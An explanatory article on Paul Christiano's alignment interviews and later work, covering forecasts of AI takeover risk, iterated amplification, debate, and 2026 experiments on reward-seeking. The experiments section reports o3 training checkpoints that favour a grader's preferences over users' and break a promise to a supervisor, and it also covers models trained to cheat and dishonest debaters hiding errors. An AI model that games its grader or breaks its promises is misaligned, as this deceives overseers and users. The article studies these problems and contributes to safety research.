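# Paul Christiano's 80,000 Hours interviews on how to contribute to AI alignment

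## Which interviews are these, and why did Christiano choose to work on alignment?

Paul Christiano is an AI researcher who works on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want. The organisation 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a great deal of good, released an interview with him on 2 October 2018 as episode #44 of its podcast. Robert Wiblin, its director of research at the time, asked Christiano why he had picked this problem, which methods might solve it and what listeners could do to help. Keiran Harris, the producer, called the first recording session his favourite episode so far, so Wiblin and Christiano recorded for another 90 minutes, bringing the interview to almost four hours.

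Episode #62 followed on 5 August 2019. Most of it covers other subjects, including whether humanity should leave a message for any intelligent species that evolves after humans go extinct, and whether selling shares in harmful companies does any good (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). In an update on alignment, Christiano changed or sharpened some of what he had said a year before.

In 2018 Christiano had recently finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and was doing machine learning research at OpenAI. By the time the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023 (*Paul Christiano*), he had left OpenAI, where he had led the invention of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He was then head of the Alignment Research Center, which was working with the big AI companies to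 identify when their models would become too unsafe to scale up further. He also sat on the trust that will come to choose most of the directors of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. When Patel interviewed him again in November 2026 (*Paul Christiano*), he was head of the Alignment Research Center after a period as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano announced on 9 September that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. He said the move neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices.

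### What alignment means

People who build a machine learning system choose a model, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and an objective, which is a score for how good the model's output is. Instead of writing rules for the system's behaviour, they train the model by running it on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to raise the score. The resulting system does well on that score, but the score may be a poor stand-in for what the builders had in mind. It is easy to score profit, website visits or presses of a button by which users rate the AI's work, but much harder to score good government or how well an AI helps people figure out what they want. Christiano's everyday example in 2018 was the YouTube algorithm that picks the next video. If its goal differs from the one its users would choose, people spend more time on YouTube without their lives getting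 better.

Christiano defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do, so an AI that tries to help but fails for lack of skill is still aligned. He used "safety" more broadly, to cover everything that might go badly with AI and both the technical and the political work that could improve the odds. He gave the example of AI systems that become very good at designing explosives or biological weapons before they become much help in negotiating treaties to control them. Even if such systems did exactly what their users wanted, they would make the world more dangerous.

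Christiano also told Wiblin and Harris that about six years earlier he had thought an aligned AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought it would suffice for the AI to respect people's short-term preferences well enough that they stay informed, stay in control and can correct course later.

### From the long-run future to machine learning

Christiano's reasons for working on alignment start from an outlook he described as utilitarian: more people matter more, and future populations will be very large. That outlook raises the question of which features of today's world could still make a difference in the distant future, and he saw two natural candidates. One was human extinction, which is permanent. The other was a change in the goals that powerful agents pursue, which can be almost as permanent because agents with goals entrench themselves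 and are hard to remove, as humans are now. He thought AI was the most likely cause of such a change. As machines take over most decisions, people in effect hand control to them, and if the machines pursue different goals, the direction of civilisation changes permanently.

That is only a reason to look at AI. He then studied how developers produce it and asked whether the machines would in fact have different goals. He concluded that there was a real technical difficulty, though not necessarily a severe one. He said he worked on it because it was plausibly hard.

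Christiano's argument relies heavily on competition, because a hard technical problem need not be dangerous if everyone can wait for the solution. In 2018 nobody knew how to build AI that was both as effective as possible and reliably on its users' side, so developers who chose caution would lose ground to those who chose effectiveness. He called competitive pressure, "in some sense", the only reason there was a problem at all. He meant more than an arms race between states. If property were perfectly secure, cautious people could opt out, stay on their own land and take things slowly. But most resources, above all those in space, have no owner yet, and whoever has the faster technology will claim more of them. He acknowledged, though, that people also want nicer things next year, and that many would use AI as soon as it was practical even if they had no rival. He guessed that without competition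 the problem would be maybe a third as large.

Christiano thought the pressure would be worse because of how long he expected takeoff to last. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having large economic effects to surpassing people at nearly everything. Many people who worried about AI expected it to last days, weeks or months, which could put one developer far enough ahead to have time to be careful. Christiano thought two years or so was more plausible. In that case, the first human-level AI would arrive in a world already full of AI that is almost as good, and its developer would have little time to be careful. He was not confident in this view. He gave a quarter or a third as the chance that the first developer would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, where others might give two-thirds.

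### Why research, if behaviour matters more?

If the trouble is a trade-off under competition, either developers can agree to hold back or researchers can find methods that remove the trade-off. Wiblin asked which of these accounted for more of the uncertainty about the outcome. Christiano ranked the difficulty of the problem first, which no one can change. He ranked people's behavior second, meaning how much they invest, whether they can reach agreements, and how far they will go out of their way to avoid a catastrophe. He ranked technical research done in advance third.

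He still favoured research, because how much a factor matters doesn't determine how hard it is to change. He called it "incredibly cheap" to add 10% to the world's advance research on alignment, at a time when only a few papers at each big machine learning conference addressed the problem directly. A similar change in how companies and governments behave would be a huge project.

Agreements are hard to check, which helps to explain the difference. Suppose two firms promise to build only AI that meets some safety standard. Neither can prove that it is keeping the promise without showing the other enough to copy its research. Even handing over all the code that runs on its computers would prove little, since a hidden team might be writing the real code elsewhere. The firms could place monitors in each other's offices and try to limit leaks. Or they could let everything leak and negotiate how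 to divide the proceeds, including how to compensate the leader for giving up its lead. Christiano thought either approach was reasonable, but the means to make serious agreements did not exist.

The argument for research is incomplete because Christiano did not estimate how much 10% more of it would improve the odds of a good outcome. Being easy to expand makes research worth expanding only if the extra work helps. The argument was also strongest in 2018, when a handful of new researchers could enlarge the field by a noticeable percentage. As the field grows, each further 10% requires more researchers.

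### The objections he took seriously

Christiano found opportunity cost the most compelling argument against working on alignment, since one more person might achieve more on some other danger, such as an engineered pandemic. He took such alternatives seriously and added odder ones, including bunkers whose occupants could repopulate the world and research into drugs that improve thinking. His reply was largely personal. He knew what he was comparatively good at, so he did not have to settle which problem should take priority. This explains his own choice but gives little help to listeners who have not yet trained in anything and are still comparing problems.

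Christiano also responded to the objection that the problem will get solved anyway. He said almost everyone in machine learning accepted that making AI do what one wants takes some work, but they disagreed about whether ordinary AI research would do that work. Many people have the intuition that it will, because developers write the code, choose the training and can look at every computation the system makes, so it shouldn't be hard to stop the system from trying to kill everyone. Christiano gave this intuition some weight, but thought it couldn't count for much without a close look at how training works. He was also impatient with researchers who took offence at the suggestion that their field might fail to do its job. Deciding whether to fund alignment is part of that job, so researchers can't settle the funding question by promising that the job will go well.

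Even if one gives this objection generous weight, it changes less than one might expect. If research makes no difference when the problem is easy, its expected value falls in proportion to the probability that the problem is easy. As Wiblin noted, a 50% probability would halve the value at most, because the research may be of some use even if the problem is easy. Someone who had judged alignment ten times as valuable as the next-best cause would still judge it five times as valuable.

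The problem might instead be so hard that technical work is hopeless and everything depends on policy. Someone unsure of the difficulty can hold both worries, believing that research is wasted if the problem is easy and also if it is hopeless. Christiano answered that there is a good chance the difficulty lies in between, and that early research reveals how hard the problem is. If alignment will call for a drastic political response, people need to find out soon, and a serious attempt that fails would give them a stronger motive to coordinate. The calculation about halving does not settle this worry, though. A person who thinks the problem is 50% likely to be easy and 40% likely to be hopeless sees only a 10% chance that research can directly change the outcome, so for them nearly all of the case for research is the early warning it provides.

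### Forecasts, 2018 to 2026

Christiano gave the possibility that AI would arrive soon more weight than its probability alone would justify. In his illustration, a researcher's work puts the field a year ahead, but the lead shrinks as other people rediscover the same things, to 11 months after five years and eight months after ten. Most of the lead would therefore remain if powerful AI arrived in ten years, whereas today's research would hardly matter if it took 50. If AI came soon, the world would also have been "asleep at the wheel", so few others would have prepared and each person who had would count for more. The decay rates were off-the-cuff guesses, but the argument depends only on leads shrinking over time.

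In the same interview he put the chance that human labour would be obsolete at about 15% within 10 years (by October 2028) and about 35% within 20 years (by October 2038). He thought serious danger could come a year or two before human labour became obsolete. He said he was very uncertain, expected his numbers to change within a year, and had not done the kind of analysis that others should defer to.

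By 2019 Christiano thought alignment made up a somewhat smaller fraction of what could go wrong with the long-term future, though "still a big chunk". Wiblin and Harris passed on a listener's question about what happens if nobody finds a solid technical solution. Christiano said researchers might solve alignment on paper before anyone builds very powerful AI. If they didn't, developers might improvise, testing each system hard in strange situations and patching what breaks. If that failed too, he still saw more than a one-third chance of a good outcome, because people might recognise the danger and hold back until they were wiser or better able to coordinate. Wiblin objected that whoever is most confident of a system's safety will release it first, and is probably wrong. Christiano answered that clear near misses would help people agree, and that such a system might cost tens of billions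 of dollars, so only a few actors could afford one and they could at least sit down and talk.

Christiano's 2023 figures are for something much harder than human-level AI. Patel asked when AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. Christiano took this to mean something like a billion times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and said 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He thought that for AI to manage this by 2030, it would have to be doing human jobs within three or four years, so two or three years before the sphere. Subtracting that gap gives about 15% by 2027 or 2028 and about 40% by 2037 or 2038 for human-level AI, close to his 2018 figures. He warned that his Dyson sphere figures were months old and perhaps predated ChatGPT, and that the reasoning he had just gone through pointed to something more like 60% by 2040.

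Three years later his forecasts were far more urgent. In a September 2026 statement, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton organises. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told the audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risk even within six to 12 months. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant by takeover that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

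On 16 November he told Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is firmer than what he said. His September estimate of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, so it may have moved less in those two months than the coverage implies. It may well have moved somewhat, since he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. His forecast of what AI will be able to do has certainly moved. He now saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, by November 2027 if developers do not slow down. That is almost a year before the date to which he had given a 15% chance in 2018.

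The risk also depends heavily on whether the companies slow down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of disaster at 50% if they press ahead as fast as they can. That figure covers three years, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). His September estimate for three years, which allowed for everything people might do in response, was 15%. The estimates come from different months, but precautions presumably account for most of the difference. This agrees with his 2018 judgement that more depends on how people behave than on research done in advance.

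According to Constantin, he argued in November that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He conceded that few people shared this view.

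## Why study the safety of existing machine learning methods?

In 2018 nobody knew what kind of system would become powerful, so anyone taking up the research Christiano favoured had to choose which kind to study. He chose what he called prosaic AI, which is powerful AI built by scaling up known machine learning methods, without discovering anything fundamental about the nature of intelligence. With these methods, developers choose a very broad class of models, such as every possible setting of the numbers in a huge neural network. They then search it for the model that scores best on their objective, usually by gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments. Christiano wanted to know whether, if this search is enough to produce powerful AI, people could also use it to produce AI that does what they want.

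Assuming that powerful AI could be built with known methods gave researchers something definite to work on, so they didn't have to speculate about future inventions. The assumption was also likely to be at least partly true. Even an AI that depends on new ideas will probably use the kind of search used in machine learning somewhere, and developers who can't use it safely will have trouble. And if known methods do suffice, powerful AI will surprise most people and leave little time for further work. Christiano thought researchers should start with the techniques they already understood, find a safe version of each that was roughly as useful, and then move on to whatever came next.

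He also expected the work to remain useful as model designs change. He pictured the learning system as a black box that AI researchers hand over to alignment researchers. The box takes inputs and produces outputs, someone scores the outputs, and the box adjusts to do better. An alignment method that works through those scores still applies when the contents of the box change. This is less true of interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings and so has to adapt when they change.

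Researchers might still study a technique that later falls out of use. In the 1960s, for example, they might have studied the alignment of expert systems, programs that reason from a large stock of facts and rules, and most AI no longer works that way. Christiano didn't feel bad about that prospect. He said that if AI takes 50 years to arrive, the details of such early work will matter little. But the work could still help, because many of the philosophical difficulties are the same for expert systems and today's systems, and solving concrete problems would be good practice for the field. He also guessed that a researcher surveying the options in 1990 would have given more than 10% of their attention to methods like today's.

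### Could search alone produce intelligence?

Christiano thought known methods could produce general intelligence mainly because a similar process, evolution, had already produced humans. Evolution varies genomes at random, keeps those whose organisms reproduce best and varies them again. One rough estimate of the computation involved comes from counting the neurons in the brains of every organism that has ever lived. On that basis, he thought machine learning experiments would certainly produce general intelligence if people scaled them up by about 20 orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 billion billion. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. He pointed out that computing had already improved by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that more money and faster machines would close part of the remaining gap.

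The comparison would fail if evolution had some advantage that the neuron count leaves out, such as the richness of the natural world. Christiano replied that most of the complexity an animal faces comes from other animals, which simulated evolution would produce by itself. The exact physics hardly matters until creatures build technology that exploits it, and by then they are already intelligent. He also doubted that the important computation happens inside cells or during the growth of an embryo, because then brains would not spend so much energy sending signals over long distances.

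Evolution might also have produced intelligence only through great luck. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, however rare those are, so human existence is little evidence of how likely that was. But octopuses are fairly intelligent too, and their last common ancestor with humans was a simple worm. Christiano credited Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom with the argument that any extremely improbable step must therefore have come very early, because it is very unlikely to have happened twice on one planet. Luck that early is no reason to expect machine learning to stall near its 2018 level, which he tentatively compared to that of insects.

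None of this shows that developers would have enough computation for the search. They can quickly test an ability whose benefits appear within seconds, but testing something like a useful form of curiosity might take many whole lifetimes. Christiano gave somewhat less than a 50% chance that the wave of enthusiasm for AI would keep growing until it produced human-level AI. Progress since then has supported the prosaic premise more strongly than he did. The systems behind the hundreds of mathematical results he cited in November 2026 are large neural networks that developers trained to score well on objectives, using far less than 20 orders of magnitude more computation.

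### What a gradual takeoff demands

Christiano expected a takeoff lasting about two years, partly because, historically, people have usually been able to make a much worse version of something before they could make a very good one. This pattern is most reliable for things people are trying hard to improve. The number of books in the world, for example, jumped suddenly, but nobody had been trying to increase it. He considered nuclear weapons the strongest exception.

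People who expect a sudden jump in AI capability often point to the large difference in achievement between humans and other primates. Christiano answered that evolution did not select primates for their ability to build a civilisation, so that ability appeared late and as a side effect. Developers do select AI systems for reasoning, so he expected it to appear earlier and in a cruder form. He thought the speed of AI progress was a better argument for a fast takeoff. If every three months brought AI equivalent to an animal with a brain twice as large, AI would go from barely useful to conferring a strategic advantage in only a few months. In the 2019 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, he told Wiblin that he considered himself agnostic about takeoff, though others in the safety community saw him as an outlier.

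The length of takeoff affects what alignment research has to deliver. A developer with a long lead could restrict its AI to a few tasks with clear goals, or to a single action that made the world much safer. In a gradual takeoff, with rivals close behind, developers can't be so selective. Companies, police forces and armies will all want to use AI, so safe methods have to work for every use and produce systems that can compete with unsafe ones. But a gradual takeoff also gives people time to learn from mistakes. Christiano compared it to pushing a new button every day, where a mistake causes a bad day but doesn't end the world until the 60th push. The early mistakes help only if they resemble the fatal one, and his main opponents on method expected a failure that an AI's good behaviour could hide.

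### MIRI's case and Christiano's replies

Those opponents, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the prosaic project was very probably doomed. They preferred to study what rational decision-making consists of, so that people might one day directly understand how an AI thinks instead of searching for any model that performs well.

MIRI first assumes, for the sake of argument, that developers have a perfect objective, which scores behaviour exactly by how good it is for people. The score still depends only on behaviour in the situations that come up during training, known as the training distribution. Some models behave perfectly there because they want what is good for people, and others because good behaviour in those situations happens to serve a different goal. Both kinds get the same score, so training does not favour the first. They may act very differently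 in situations that training did not cover.

Humans are the standard example. Evolution selected our ancestors for how many offspring they had, but it gave them a complicated mix of drives that led to plenty of children in the environment of the time, rather than the main goal of having offspring. People have since changed their environment far faster than evolution can change their drives, so those drives now lead to children less reliably. A designer who wanted creatures devoted to reproduction would be very disappointed with the result.

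Christiano agreed that the example shows a possible problem, but he didn't think it gave any reason to believe the problem is unsolvable. Evolution tests organisms in whatever environment they live in, whereas developers can choose the situations they train on. In adversarial training, a person or another AI looks for situations where the model would behave badly, and the developers train on those too. In the evolutionary analogy, an adversary who noticed that humans cared about art would place them in environments full of chances to make it, and select against anyone who then had no children.

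His other reply was to aim for corrigibility, an AI's disposition to help people understand and correct it. Christiano thought this disposition would be easier to preserve across many situations than an exact notion of human flourishing, and that people could fix the remaining errors in the next system. MIRI's researchers doubted that slow and less intelligent humans could usefully steer such a process, but Christiano expected each generation of trusted AI systems to do most of the work of correcting the next. The original objection still applies to corrigibility, though, because a model could be corrigible during training and stop being so afterwards.

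When Wiblin asked how the dispute would look in 50 years, Christiano gave a 50 to 60% chance that he would prove clearly right and a 10 to 20% chance that he would prove clearly wrong. He thought it only somewhat more likely than not that researchers could make systems like existing ones safe, but he considered that enough to justify trying until they succeeded or understood why they couldn't. If they understood why they had failed, they could argue to the rest of the field that it should change direction.

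### The exchange over Kohli

Christiano considered his views much closer to MIRI's than those of almost anyone else in machine learning. The difference shows in his 2019 response to the views of Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind researcher on AI reliability whom Wiblin had interviewed a few weeks before. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces the exchange. Wiblin summarized Kohli's view as being that alignment problems turn up everywhere in machine learning, that safety and capabilities work blur together, and that researchers would probably fix the problems as they went along.

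Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought a good solution was more likely than not, and that things might well turn out fine even without special effort by people who worry about the distant future. But he saw a "tens of percent" chance that humanity would fail and lose most of the future's value. Kohli had compared the task to communicating with another person. Christiano replied that an AI that misunderstands its users is a poor product, so companies have strong reasons to fix it. He worried more about an AI that understands what its users want but isn't trying to give it to them.

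He therefore didn't think that work on just any AI product helps. The average project brings both the dangers and their solutions forward, so the odds stay about the same. People who want to change the odds have to pick problems that companies don't need to solve to make money. He thought that speeding up all of AI would be roughly neutral for alignment, while Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, commented that he would count it as bad news. Christiano now seems closer to Bensinger's view. His November 2026 proposal that developers stop improving their training algorithms for a while makes sense only if extra time is valuable.

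Christiano and Kohli largely agreed on technical methods. Ordinary training provides no information about catastrophic failures in situations that have never come up. Adversarial training can supply some of that information, but Christiano acknowledged that no adversary will find every such situation. Researchers can partly make up for this with interpretability or with verification, which means proving that a system behaves acceptably over a range of inputs.

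### What happens as models train for longer

Recent experiments are relevant to the dispute with MIRI. In reinforcement learning, a grader (often an automatic program) scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do the task as its developers intended, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model look identical.

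To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. The team, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and academic papers, and trained copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain style of code while users preferred the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it thinks the grader likes, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents gave users the opposite preference because a model that learned only about the grader's might assume that users shared it.

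The researchers applied this test to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more and more as training went on. This trend was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The results changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or set either of them against a made-up EU law.

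They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it could finish its task only by using it. The documents gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences, and the model broke its promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
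| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the striking result is how far a belief about the grader could lower that rate. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another safety group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat for high scores. Its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

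These results support MIRI's claim that you can't tell from a good score what a model is pursuing. They don't establish the whole argument, because the graders in real training have flaws, and MIRI claims the trouble would remain even if the graders had no flaws. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), says that even with a perfect grader, a model could go wrong in situations where nobody is grading it. The results also come from versions of o3 without safety training, which may behave differently from the model OpenAI released.

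The results are also a problem for adversarial training, which works by finding situations where a bad model scores worse than a good one. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores well in any situation. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to derive the hypothesis that more varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

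The comparison with evolution also has some mathematical support. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how traits spread under selection, also describes reinforcement learning. Its estimates closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training, including traits that the reward did not target.

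Still, reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. This was one person's attempt on one model during a course, so it casts more doubt on how general the effect is than on the o3 result. Developers can also look inside a model, as Christiano had hoped. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model never mentioned grading. In another model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

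The experiments' implications for corrigibility are less clear. The late version of o3 kept its promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so whoever controls the grading has considerable power to steer such a model. But a corrigible AI would also accept correction when nobody was grading it, which a model that cared only about the grade would have no reason to do.

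## How were amplification and debate meant to work, and have they?

The o3 experiments show how strongly a model can come to follow its grader, so a lot depends on whether the grader can tell good behaviour from bad. A person can do this while the AI is less capable than people are. In 2018 Christiano was concerned with what happens after that. Many people who argued that alignment is intractable imagined a human trying to train a superintelligence, and much of the existing research relied on a human who could understand what the AI was doing. He therefore divided the problem in two. Researchers have to learn how to train an aligned AI when the overseer, the person or system that judges its behaviour during training, is smarter than the AI. They also have to produce that overseer.

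### The amplification loop

Iterated amplification was Christiano's proposal for producing the overseer. Training starts with a weak AI, which a human can oversee alone. Once the AI is good enough to be useful, the human does the overseeing with several copies of it as assistants. This team is slower than a single copy but should be more capable, so it can train a slightly better AI. Copies of the better AI then become the new assistants, and the process repeats. If H is the human and Xₙ is the AI after n rounds, then:

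Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₙ))

Amplify(H, Xₙ) is the human, H, working with copies of the AI Xₙ. Distillation trains one fast model to reproduce the answers of that slower, more capable team. The new model can also learn from scores the team gives it.

To explain how the team could stay ahead, Christiano described one smart person overseen by 20 people who are very slightly less smart. In training the gap would be tiny, because the overseers are copies of the AI from one small adjustment earlier. If the AI thinks for two seconds before each decision, each of the 20 copies also gets two seconds, so the team can do 20 times as much thinking. That only helps if a question such as "how good was this action?" breaks down into easier questions that the copies can answer separately. Researchers use the term "factored cognition" for splitting a hard task into small pieces that someone can solve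 without knowing the whole.

The overseers have two jobs. They score what the AI does, and training adjusts the AI to raise its scores, so the overseers have to judge actions better than the AI they are training. They also check that the AI will behave reliably in situations that ordinary training doesn't cover, using methods such as adversarial training and interpretability. Christiano said researchers understood this checking less well than the scoring. As the AI improves, its copies take over nearly all of the human's work, but their judgements are still supposed to derive from what a human would have said.

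### An invented example

Suppose an AI can read only 1,000 words at a time and has to summarise a book of 100,000 words. A hundred copies of the AI each summarise a different 1,000-word piece in 50 words. That leaves 5,000 words, so five more copies each summarise 20 of the summaries. A last copy turns those five results into a summary of the whole book, although no copy has read more than 1,000 words.

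This takes 106 steps. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the final summary has a 0.99¹⁰⁶, or about 34%, chance of being right. If a checker caught and fixed nine out of ten errors, each step would be right 99.9% of the time and the summary about 90% of the time.

Errors matter even more in iterated amplification, because the next AI learns from the team's answers. An AI trained on faulty summaries would probably make more mistakes per step, and its copies would form the next team. Real tasks are often more forgiving than this one, since a slip about a minor character rarely ruins a summary. But if the checkers are copies of the same model, they may miss the errors they would have made themselves.

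### Debate and the judge who lacks the expertise

In 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei also proposed debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, who rewards the more convincing one. Christiano gave the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. Without debate, people could either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up everything an AI could do that they don't understand. In a debate, a second AI attacks the proposal and the first one answers, until they reach a point that the judge can assess. The second AI can choose any line of attack, so if it loses, that suggests the other lines would have failed too, even though the judge heard only one.

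Both debaters argue for whatever they expect to win, and neither is assigned to tell the truth or to lie. Christiano acknowledged that it would be surprising if honesty were the best strategy, because true and helpful answers are a tiny fraction of what a debater could say, and something that merely sounds nice might do better. He hoped that a careful judge could start from easy questions and build up. If the judge's quick guesses are fairly reliable, a short debate that ends in a quick guess should be more reliable, and a longer debate that ends in a short debate more reliable still. He did not know whether any judge is good enough to start this process, or whether humans are.

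Christiano worried less about human bias than about whether debate favours the truth at all when the subject is far beyond the judge. He imagined a smart, well-trained judge who knows no calculus listening to two quantum physicists argue about the result of an experiment, and called it "an incredibly intimidating prospect". Experts often convince people who know slightly less than they do, but he saw no good record of this when the gap is very large. He was much less worried about random mistakes. A judge who erred at random even 40% of the time would be fine, because those errors average out over training. Consistent errors don't average out, and debaters can learn to exploit them.

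Christiano thought it very likely that amplification and debate would either both work or both fail, because both use AI to help people evaluate AI. Both also break a hard question into smaller ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explains that the main difference is who answers the smaller questions. In amplification, independent copies of the AI answer them, while in debate, debaters defending a side do. By the 2019 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Christiano saw the two approaches converging. OpenAI researchers who had started from one were running experiments that increasingly resembled those of the other.

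### Objections and obstacles

Some critics thought amplification was hopeless because getting 20 AIs to form a team that is both aligned and smarter than its members already requires solving the whole alignment problem. They argued that anyone who could do that would understand alignment well enough not to need the rest of the scheme. Christiano agreed that this was an open question. His case for optimism was that the team starts with aligned members and only has to oversee an AI very slightly smarter than they are. That makes each round look manageable, but it doesn't show that good members make a good team. In the book example, they usually don't unless someone catches their errors.

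Other critics thought reliability was the impossible part, since the overseers have to establish it again in every round. Christiano conceded that it looked really hard, but he saw no fundamental reason it couldn't be done, and machine learning researchers were exploring several plausible approaches. Some people also thought the whole scheme was unnecessary because they expected alignment to be easy enough without it.

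Christiano named three obstacles to using either scheme. The first was engineering at scale. Human judgements are expensive, so developers would have to train models to stand in for the human judge most of the time. The second was that the AI of 2018 could barely hold a debate worth studying. The third, which he considered the most important, was finding out whether the schemes were a good idea at all. He thought it realistic that developers would fairly soon be able to train a powerful AI this way, whether or not anyone had good reason to trust the result.

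### Early tests

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program, standing in for the human, split each question into subquestions, passed them to the AI and combined the answers. The AI began by answering at random, learned to answer the questions that needed no help, and then used those answers to learn to answer harder ones. A second model learned to imitate the program so that the researchers didn't have to consult the program every time.

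The AI was never given the correct answers, but it learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on them, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. So errors need not accumulate, at least when there is an exact way to split the question. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up messy real-world questions.

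Experiments with people were meant to answer that question. The research organisation Ought focused on factored cognition, and in 2019 Christiano told Wiblin that Ought was starting to scale up its experiments and that OpenAI was hiring people to run its own. The hope was that people could answer a very broad range of questions if they had enough time and help. Ought later turned to building a research assistant called Elicit. In 2021 OpenAI tried something close to the invented example above on real books. It trained a model to summarise passages and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. The model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

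Experiments with debate ran into the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many subclaims that are extremely hard to check. Both debaters may know that there is a mistake somewhere, but the honest one can't find it to show the judge. Someone who knew that the book summary was wrong would have a similar problem, with 106 steps that each look 99% sound.

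Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed new debate rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by hiding its mistake well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than its opponent.

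The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. The book summary would fail this test, since raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the probability of the whole from 34% to 90%. In July 2026 the team corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their definition of stability. The proof also concerns idealised debaters, so it doesn't settle what AI systems learn when developers train them to debate.

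### Debate with people as judges

Short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions in the first experiments. Debate did help in later experiments, where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Some of that gain may have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which is easier than helping a judge follow a difficult argument.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Christiano's question by using judges who lacked expertise and debaters who had no text hidden from the judges. The researchers divided 507 people among five conditions. In the main debate condition, each person chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged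 for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change.

This is encouraging, but random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The questions also depended more on unfamiliar facts than on long chains of reasoning, and no domain experts had verified the statements. Accuracy after the debate was higher, at 65.3%, when the researchers combined individual judgements in a vote weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

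Carro and colleagues also tried eight AI models as judges, without giving them any false beliefs. Only GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B showed a significant change. The table compares those two and Claude Sonnet 4 with the human judges.

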